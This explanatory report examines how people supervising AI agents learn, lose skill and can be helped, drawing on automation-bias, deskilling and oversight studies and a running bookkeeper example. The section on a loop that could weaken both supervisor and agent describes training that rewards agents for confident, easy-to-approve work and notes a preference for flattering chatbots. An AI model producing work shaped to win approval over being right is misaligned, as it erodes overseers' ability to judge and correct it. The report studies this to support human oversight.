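Better understanding did not clearly lead to better adjustment. The instructed group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and people's final scores did not predict their satisfaction. Those whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to think that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7 percent of the variation. Keen users may have both learned more and enjoyed themselves more. Some participants also complained about missing music, which instruction could not have fixed.

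Instruction may have made people more willing to try. Confidence with computers rose in 22 of the 30 instructed participants and 16 of the other 32. Kulesza and colleagues report a significant result, but they compared the 22 with an even split. A direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. The study resembles Berry and Broadbent's work on simulated factories, where instruction also improved people's answers to questions more readily than their control of the factory.

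### Teaching people where a model fails

A supervisor may not need to know how a model works if she knows which cases it gets wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested this with a simulated AI that answered questions about passages of text. Of the 11 topics, the AI was always right on some and always wrong on the others. Fifty trainees worked through nine examples. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, and wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

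In the test, trainees could answer a question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 people had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. On a 0 to 100 scale of how closely an answer matches the correct wording, trainees averaged 58.2 and untrained people 57.6. Trainees did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they handed over (50.7 against 57.8).

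The untrained group had more information during the test, which makes the tie less discouraging. But only 25 of the 50 trainees had written down the right lessons. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. Trainees with the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, though those with the right lessons may already have been more careful readers. Even those trainees often failed to follow their own rules, which stayed on the screen throughout the test.

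Two of the 11 topics did not appear in training. On these, trainees scored 70.9 and untrained people 72.9, so there was no sign that the training transferred. It was very unlikely to transfer because the researchers had chosen at random which topics the AI would get wrong, so trainees who knew that it failed on soccer could not infer whether it would fail on music.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used real models. They used software to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and to describe each group in words. People then learned these descriptions in a short *onboarding* session before they started work. The two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model now long out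 of date.

| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus advice on screen about when to use the AI | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice on screen, no onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, and people also took less time per photograph. People with and without onboarding had all seen a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, so the card alone does not explain the gain.

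The evidence that the particular lessons mattered is weaker. Onboarding with lessons from an older method led to 80.4 percent accuracy, not significantly better than no onboarding. But the two kinds of onboarding differ by only 2.2 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so practice may explain much of the result, although Mozannar and colleagues conclude that practice alone does not explain it.

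In Mozannar's experiment, permanent on-screen advice did not add to the benefit of onboarding. The experiment did not include an aid that a trainer gradually withdraws, which might work differently because learners have to take over the judgement themselves. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such temporary support helps people learn a new system.

#### Why the lessons failed for exam questions

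Onboarding had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than the participants that there was little to gain, and that its explanations often admitted uncertainty anyway. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other causes. They judged whether a failure pattern is worth teaching by two measures:

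coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors,

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern.

Before its update, the bookkeeper's agent got half of all foreign-currency invoices wrong and all the others right. If 200 of 1,000 invoices are foreign, "foreign currency" has a coverage of 100 percent and an error ratio of 100 ÷ 100 = 1, so it is an ideal lesson. After the update, the agent makes only 50 errors, spread evenly over all invoices, with 10 on foreign ones. Although the agent has improved, the lesson is now nearly useless, because its coverage has fallen to 20 percent and its error ratio to 10 ÷ 190, or about 0.05.

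Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, covering 37.6 percent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2 percent, so a user who learned it would have had no warning of the other 88.8 percent. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that lessons about failure patterns may cover a smaller share of errors as models improve. A hospital might lower the threshold to teach rarer failures, but its staff would then have more patterns to remember.

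Useful patterns did exist for the exam questions, but the failure may have occurred because Mozannar's software missed them. The software did poorly when Stringham and colleagues tested it on patterns they already knew.

Whether teaching helped also depended on what was measured. In a new user study, teaching helped people predict when the model would make a mistake, but it did not make people and the model more accurate together. A person may know an answer is suspect and still be unable to find the right one. The prediction can still be useful to the bookkeeper, because she can send a suspect tax code to the firm's accountant.

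### Meeting a failure before it matters

A trainer can let people experience failures instead of describing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand.

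In a second session, the students practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned all of them that it might fail and told them to cross-check. The aid then failed to report two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test that followed, it handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

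| | Had experienced misses in training | Had only received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked its second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |

The difference at the first miss is very large, although the percentages represent only about two of 11 students and eight of ten. By the second miss, the difference had disappeared. One real failure had apparently taught the warned students what the others had learned in training. The benefit of training was that the first failure happened where it could do no harm. If the bookkeeper needs to miss one duplicate before she starts looking for them, it is better that she miss a planted one. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it does not show how long the lesson lasts.

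The lesson about missing alarms also did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74 percent of all students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but apparently did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

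Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees need to experience failures of every main function. For the invoice agent, that means planting wrong suppliers, expired prices, wrong accounts and missed duplicates in the training, rather than relying on one striking example to make the bookkeeper careful about everything.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures influenced them more than good performance did. A trainer can use failures to teach, but also has to show the agent's successes in fair proportion. A bookkeeper who has seen only planted failures may waste hours rechecking work that is nearly always right.

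### General warnings and specific rules

The students who overlooked the first missing alarm had received an explicit warning shortly before. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes also failed. In another study it reviews, a short lesson designed to discredit AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but the AI's false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. People can evidently believe that AI makes mistakes without doubting the particular answer in front of them.

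A more specific instruction worked better for human proctors of the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use in admissions. The proctors watch recordings of test sessions and check the AI's alerts about cheating. One kind of alert appears when a test taker's typing looks like copying instead of composing. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes how researchers attached fabricated alerts to old sessions in which nobody had cheated and presented them to proctors as ordinary work.

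The proctors accepted half the fabricated alerts, even though they were experienced and consistently scored above 90 percent on the company's measures of accuracy. Such scores can be misleading when most alerts are correct. If 95 of 100 alerts in a test are correct, a proctor who accepts all 100 without watching any video scores 95 percent.

Duolingo then changed its guidelines without changing the AI or the screen. It now told proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they made the final decision, and it required them to find independent evidence in the video before upholding one.

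| | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |

Proctors became better at telling genuine alerts from fabricated ones, not just more reluctant to uphold alerts. Under the old guidelines, they upheld 91 percent of genuine alerts and 50 percent of fabricated ones, a gap of 41 points. The gap grew to 58 points under the new guidelines. But the company tested the guidelines one after the other and didn't assign proctors to them at random, so something else may have changed in between.

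If one alert in ten is false, the new guidelines protect about two more innocent people per 100 alerts but let almost four more cheats go. Duolingo might well accept this, since a falsely accused person can lose a university place or a visa. If accusing an innocent person and missing a cheat were equally bad, the change would be worthwhile only if more than 16 percent of alerts were false.

The bookkeeper's equivalent would be a rule that she may not accept "no duplicates found" until she has looked at the supplier's recent payments herself. With only a warning that the agent can make mistakes, she would have to decide when to doubt it. Faas and colleagues report that their volunteer graders also wanted a clear account of their tasks and responsibilities. The graders preferred to look for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, rather than check every answer.

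Subject knowledge helps people apply such rules, but only to a degree. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public recruited online, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 percent. The tutors' advantage disappeared when the AI also gave its reasoning in text. Experience also did little to protect the machine-learning practitioners whom Kaur and colleagues tested with ready-made charts.

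### Noticing one's own lapses

Training has the weakest record against failures of attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice does not overcome *complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little. Both experts and beginners become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

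Bahner's students became less complacent about alarms after experiencing two misses, but 18 percent of them still overlooked a fault. Duolingo's proctors accepted fewer false alerts after the guidelines changed, but still accepted 29 percent of the fabricated ones. A firm can expect training to reduce such errors, but should not count on it to eliminate them.

A person whose attention has lapsed will find it hard to notice the lapse itself, so she might do better to watch for outward signs in her behavior. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible false statements into a language model's answers and recorded 77 people working with it. People who relied less on the model read the task carefully and moved through the material in small steps. Those who relied on it too much often copied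 and pasted, skipped the initial reading and kept going back to the model. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it.

These patterns are correlations, so forbidding people to copy and paste would not necessarily make them careful, but the patterns could still serve as warning signs. The bookkeeper might learn to open the original invoice whenever she hesitates, and to take a break if she has approved 30 drafts without opening one. She can count approvals even when she is too tired to judge her own fatigue.

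To find out whether this works, the firm would need a realistic simulation in which the bookkeeper handles a full day's archived invoices alongside her usual phone calls and emails, with two or three errors planted late in the afternoon. An hour of practice in a quiet room would test whether she can recognise an error, but would be weak evidence of whether she notices one late in a busy day. Because each day would contain so few errors, the firm would also need many such days, or many bookkeepers, to measure an improvement.

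### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains three provisions about what supervisors should know. Article 4, which applies to AI systems in general, requires the companies that provide or use them to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough "AI literacy" for the work. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits and remain aware of automation bias.

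The literacy duty took effect in February 2025, and most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing the literacy duty from companies and instead requiring itself and the member states to encourage literacy training. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Employers need to check the current consolidated text because the amendments affect both what they must do and when.

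The Act lists detecting cheating in exams at educational institutions as a high-risk use, but not paying invoices, so only the general literacy provision is likely to apply to the bookkeeper's firm. None of the three articles sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. An employer could make its staff fully aware of automation bias through a lecture, and they might still accept half the false alerts.

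## Learning and losing skill while the AI does the work

After her training, the bookkeeper may work alongside the agent for years, and that work can strengthen or weaken the skills she learned. She used to choose the ledger account for every invoice, but now the agent chooses and she steps in only when it gets stuck. She therefore gets much less practice at the judgement she needs to check the agent's choices.

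### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails.

1. Automation takes over routine work and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not automate.
2. Routine work is what maintained the operator's skill.
3. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.
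4. Therefore, automation leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they are most needed.

Bainbridge supported the second premise with what was known about skill and memory. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and then swings above and below the target, much like the players in the beer game. Such skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring the plant may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades without use, as with a school subject someone passed an exam in years ago.

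An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have these skills. The bookkeeper's successor may lack her skills for the same reason, having never processed an invoice without the agent.

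Bainbridge thought monitoring involved a contradiction, because a firm installs a computer that decides better than the operator and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this an "impossible task", which is too strong for much office work, because people can often check an answer they could not have produced. A bookkeeper can confirm in a minute that two payments are duplicates, even if she would never have found them among 10,000 others.

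The argument also applies less to the bookkeeper than to a pilot with seconds to act, since she can hold a payment while she looks up a rule. Bainbridge herself thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. But the bookkeeper will look up the rule only if she notices that something is wrong, which also takes practice.

### A loop that could weaken both supervisor and agent

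Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use AI get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting what they read, so they become worse at all three and approve the AI's work more carelessly.

They add that careless approvals could then make the agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. An alert supervisor may reject a plan that a tired one accepts because it reads well. If developers count both approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next careless approval more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval is a poor measure of whether the work was right.

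Mitchell and colleagues call the loop a potential one, and its links differ greatly in how much evidence they have.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who use AI get less practice | Programmers with AI help met fewer errors in an experiment |
| Less practice weakens existing skill | One study of doctors, with other possible explanations |
| Less practice hinders the learning of new skill | A randomised experiment with programmers |
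| Weaker skill leads to careless approval | Plausible, but people also approve carelessly for other reasons |
| Careless approvals become training signals | Training on feedback is common, but nobody has shown how much of it is careless |
| Training then makes agents easier to approve and harder to judge | Conjecture, though people do prefer chatbots that flatter them |

The slogan also overstates the evidence, which mostly concerns people who hand work to an AI system, not people who oversee one. A bookkeeper who works out the right account before looking at the agent's choice is practising while she supervises. She risks losing her skill if she stops forming her own judgements.

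### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals measure doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after.

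| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100 than before (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

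The last row of the table suggests that something besides skill may have changed. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Yet these doctors found adenomas no more often with AI than they previously had without it. Either they had become worse even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation is quite possible, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

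If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, but long enough to get into the habit of waiting for a marker on the screen. The study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which might have shown whether they were searching less carefully. The distinction matters to hospitals because doctors who have lost skill need practice to restore it, while those with a bad habit may only need to change how they search.

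Other research on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal" for AI-assisted examinations.

### Learning a new programming library

A supervisor may also never acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half could also ask a chat assistant, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

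The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice. The median programmer without AI met three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the median programmer with AI met one.

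How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
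| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only two or three minutes longer than those who handed all the work to the AI. But people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway, and a group of two is too small to prove much. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that operators who had to keep a log to stay attentive could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

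The experiment measured learning over about an hour, among people who earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. Someone who needed Trio for her job would have more reason to learn it. But she might learn even less if she used an agent, because it would do the work without her asking any questions. As with the simulated factories, a quiz may not show how well she would do the work itself.

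An employer who sees only finished work cannot tell whether an employee is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point in a study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to support practice and the other uses it to avoid practice. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests without AI can separate the two, since they admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second.

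### Experienced users: more skill or more trust?

Records of AI product use cover far more people than any experiment. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether people are gaining new ones. It also cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

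Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

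Anthropic sees experienced users' higher rate of interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. The higher rate may also reflect better instincts about when to step in.

However, these numbers could arise without any change in skill. Suppose a user can recognise one bad action in every 20. While the AI asks her to approve each action, she stops the bad ones by declining them. Once she turns the approval prompts off, she can stop them only by interrupting, so she interrupts more often even though her judgement hasn't changed. She may even catch fewer bad actions than before, because some will finish before she notices them.

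The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, and people who dislike handing over control probably don't use an agent that much.

The rise in automatic approval shows that experienced users rely on the agent more. This may be justified if they have learned where it is reliable, but it can also make them less alert. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his research on AI that gives direct answers instead of helping people think. People who used it relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

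A researcher could separate skill from trust by planting the same kinds of error in a person's tenth and five-hundredth sessions. If she had become more skilled, she would stop more of the bad actions without stopping more of the good ones. If she only trusted the agent more, she would stop fewer of both.

#### What expertise is worth

Knowledge of the work itself seems to help people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had an AI model rate each user's expertise at the task. For example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catch the unusual case it mishandles.

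Sessions by novices ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at the intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. This fits Bainbridge's third premise, that difficult moments call for skill. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a supervisor can lose some of her mastery without much harm.

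The ratings may exaggerate the effect. The model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. A person whose session went well could therefore look more expert than she was.

### Practice built into the work

A firm can try to preserve skill by changing how people work with AI day to day. Mitchell and colleagues list several methods, and one of the simplest is for supervisors to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A supervisor who has already written "asset" beside the new pump cannot accept the agent's "repair" without thinking, and has to explain the difference. She also gets practice and leaves a record for later review.

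Doing this for every invoice would cancel the benefit of having an agent, so suppose the bookkeeper does it for three randomly chosen invoices a day. At five minutes each, this takes 15 minutes a day and produces 750 recorded judgements in a year of 250 working days. If the agent errs on one invoice in 100, seven or eight of those judgements will be on invoices it got wrong, made without seeing its answer. She can also compare her answers with the correct ones to see whether her skill is slipping.

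But if her error rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, she would need about 750 judgements before the decline and 750 after it to detect the change reliably, by the formula for comparing two versions of an instruction. A serious loss of skill could therefore go unnoticed for a year. Choosing difficult invoices instead of random ones would reveal it sooner, because she would make more mistakes on them.

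#### Working without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was impractical. The bookkeeper could process invoices without the agent one morning a month. She should include unusual invoices from the archive, since an ordinary morning may bring none in foreign currencies or for new machines. Bainbridge also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, because no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

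She warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm that plants errors can largely avoid this loss of trust by revealing afterwards which errors it planted.

People may not practice without AI, even when they agree to. In an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. After clearer instructions, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. A firm could instead schedule sessions when the agent is unavailable.

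The firm may also doubt that the practice is worth paying for, especially if its agent is excellent. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

#### Prompts that force people to think

Researchers have also tried to make people think when they make a decision. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that *cognitive forcing functions* could reduce overreliance on AI. These features require or encourage a person to engage with a question instead of just accepting an answer. An application might delay the AI's answer, let the user decide whether to see it, or ask her a question before she approves an action. For high-stakes decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking, "What evidence would change your mind?"

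Duolingo's rule that proctors must find their own evidence before upholding an alert works similarly, and proctors rejected more fabricated alerts after Duolingo introduced it. But proctors have to watch the video to find evidence, whereas a bookkeeper can answer a written question with the same few words every time. After a hundred prompts, she may be filling in the box as mechanically as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. A better prompt would ask for something she can get only by checking, such as the date of the last payment to the supplier.

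Such prompts may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Evidence that a prompt prevents a mistake today also doesn't show that it preserves skill over a year. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less from a display so well designed that they could take in the information without thinking. For the same reason, the side-by-side records that help the bookkeeper find duplicates quickly might teach her little about finding them herself.

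### When person and machine teach each other

When the bookkeeper corrects an invoice, the agent may improve, but she learns little. *Reciprocal human-machine learning* is meant to help both of them learn from the exchange. *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)* (Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav, 2023) bases the idea partly on Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts in pairs.

*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Fusion, in which an expert and a machine-learning model classify text messages together. The two repeatedly exchange feedback about the task, and each adjusts how it represents what it knows. The researchers developed Fusion through two case studies of online forums, one on drug trafficking and one on hacker attacks. They then ran two experiments that tracked what the people and the models learned over eight cycles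 of feedback, and drew up design principles for similar systems.

The bookkeeper and the invoice agent might begin a cycle by separately choosing accounts for the same 20 invoices. They would then compare answers and give their evidence wherever they disagreed. If the agent had overlooked a contract, the bookkeeper would add an example or change its instructions. If it had found a tax rule she had forgotten, she would revise her own understanding. A new batch of 20 would show whether either had improved.

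This could also weaken the loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear, because the agent would learn from judgements based on evidence rather than quick approvals. But growing agreement between the bookkeeper and the agent would not be enough to show success, since both might come to make the same mistake. The firm would have to test each separately on new invoices with known answers.

Classifying messages is also much simpler than supervising 40 linked steps. An expert can directly compare her label with the model's, but the bookkeeper and the agent might reach the same payment by different routes, one of them unsound. The method would suit single decisions within the agent's work, such as choosing an account, better than the work as a whole.

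### Will people adapt?

One objection to these worries is that the losses are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may do the same with agents. If so, firms that redesign work around today's difficulties are adapting to a phase that will soon end.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are more demanding to use than search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a plan already under way. They also cite users' reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Neither shows that the effects will last, and brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch a bad payment.

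Their stronger reply is that people need time to adapt, and agents are changing fast. People could learn a search engine's weaknesses because it worked in much the same way for years, but an update to an agent can make a supervisor's knowledge of it out of date.

The existing studies can't settle how using AI affects skill in the long term. The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months, so they may have recovered later or got even worse. Researchers would need to test AI users working without it after one, two and five years, and compare them with colleagues who had never used it.

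Some skills can be lost permanently without harm. Few bookkeepers can still add a long column of figures quickly in their heads, but their accounts are no worse because software adds reliably. Bookkeepers still need to know how to choose the right account for a transaction, as long as AI agents make mistakes in choosing it and somebody has to notice them.

Adaptation is also easier for people who learned the work before AI took it over. The bookkeeper can refresh her memory of how to account for a new machine. A trainee who has only approved the agent's drafts has no such memory, so the firm will have to set aside invoices for her to learn from, including some that the agent could have handled.

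## Changing the system instead of the supervisor

Training and practice are meant to make the bookkeeper capable of doing her job. The firm could instead reduce the job by changing the agent and the procedures around it until she has enough time and attention for the work that remains. Simon thought organisations had always done something like this for their people.

### How organisations cope with limited minds

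In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly in the 1930s. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but kept arguing over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. Simon's economics books implied that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure that. The works official therefore judged spending by the state of a green space, and the recreation official by whether children could play with adult guidance.

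People who cannot tell how their actions affect a final goal often judge those actions by a nearer goal that they can observe. Simon listed this as one way to make an unmanageable decision manageable, along with satisficing and dividing the decision among specialists. He described large organisations as "machinery for coping with the limits" of people's ability to understand and calculate.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) explains that people divide the work by establishing each fact where the skill and information for it are, then sending it to a "collecting point" where somebody decides, so nobody has to be an expert on everything. For the $12,000 pump, warehouse staff know whether it arrived, the purchasing manager knows the agreed price, and the bookkeeper knows how to account for it. If the invoice agent collects the delivery record and the price, the bookkeeper has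 only the accounting left to judge.

Procedures also filter what reaches her. In the 1971 talk quoted by Conversable Economist, Simon argued that a management information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, rather than supply everything she needs. Later researchers developed the same approach. Galbraith (1974) used Simon's theory to explain why an organisation's form depends on how uncertain its tasks are. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien discuss how control systems, communication, governance and incentives direct attention inside firms.

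Dividing supervision among people can leave some problems unnoticed. In a study published in 1958, Simon and a colleague asked executives to identify the main problem in a written case about a company. Most sales and accounting executives named sales, while manufacturing executives named internal organisation. If a firm divides the supervision of its invoice agent by department, the purchasing manager may watch prices and the bookkeeper may watch accounts, while nobody notices that the agent converts foreign prices twice.

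### Giving the bookkeeper less to decide

The firm could change the invoice agent in several ways, each of which relieves a different limit.

| Change | What it means for the invoice agent | What it saves the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more meaningful decisions | One request per payment, naming the supplier, the purchase and the bank account | Attention spent on requests she can't interpret |
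| Modules with checkable results | The agent confirms the supplier against the firm's records before it looks at the price | Keeping 40 linked steps in mind |
| Reversible actions | Payments wait three days before they leave | Having to foresee every error |
| Tighter permissions | The agent can draft payments but cannot change bank details | Considering outcomes that can no longer happen |
| Review by sampling | She checks three random invoices a day | Time spent on routine items |
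| Automated checks | A program sends her only the doubtful invoices | Time and attention |

Restricting the agent's permissions has the most direct effect. In Simon's model of choice, the supervisor has to consider *Sₐ*, the set of outcomes that might follow from approving a draft. If the agent cannot change bank details, she can remove one of the worst outcomes from that set without checking anything. An instruction not to change them is weaker, because the agent may misread it.

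Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one kind of action at a time, without treating success at one kind as evidence about another. A thousand correctly paid electricity bills would not justify letting the agent add suppliers. Jarmak also warns that a review can record a rejection without stopping the action. The bookkeeper can test for this by rejecting a harmless one-dollar payment and checking whether it goes through. Jarmak's advice draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and she notes that the strength of the evidence varies by topic.

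Some designs prevent errors that no supervisor could be expected to see. Suppose an agent sends a payment and crashes before recording it. When it restarts, it finds no record and pays again. Jarmak's remedy is to save the intended payment and give it a permanent identifier before sending it, so that the bank's system can recognise a second request as a repeat and return the first result. This prevents duplicates that the agent causes, but not those that arise when a supplier sends the same bill under two numbers.

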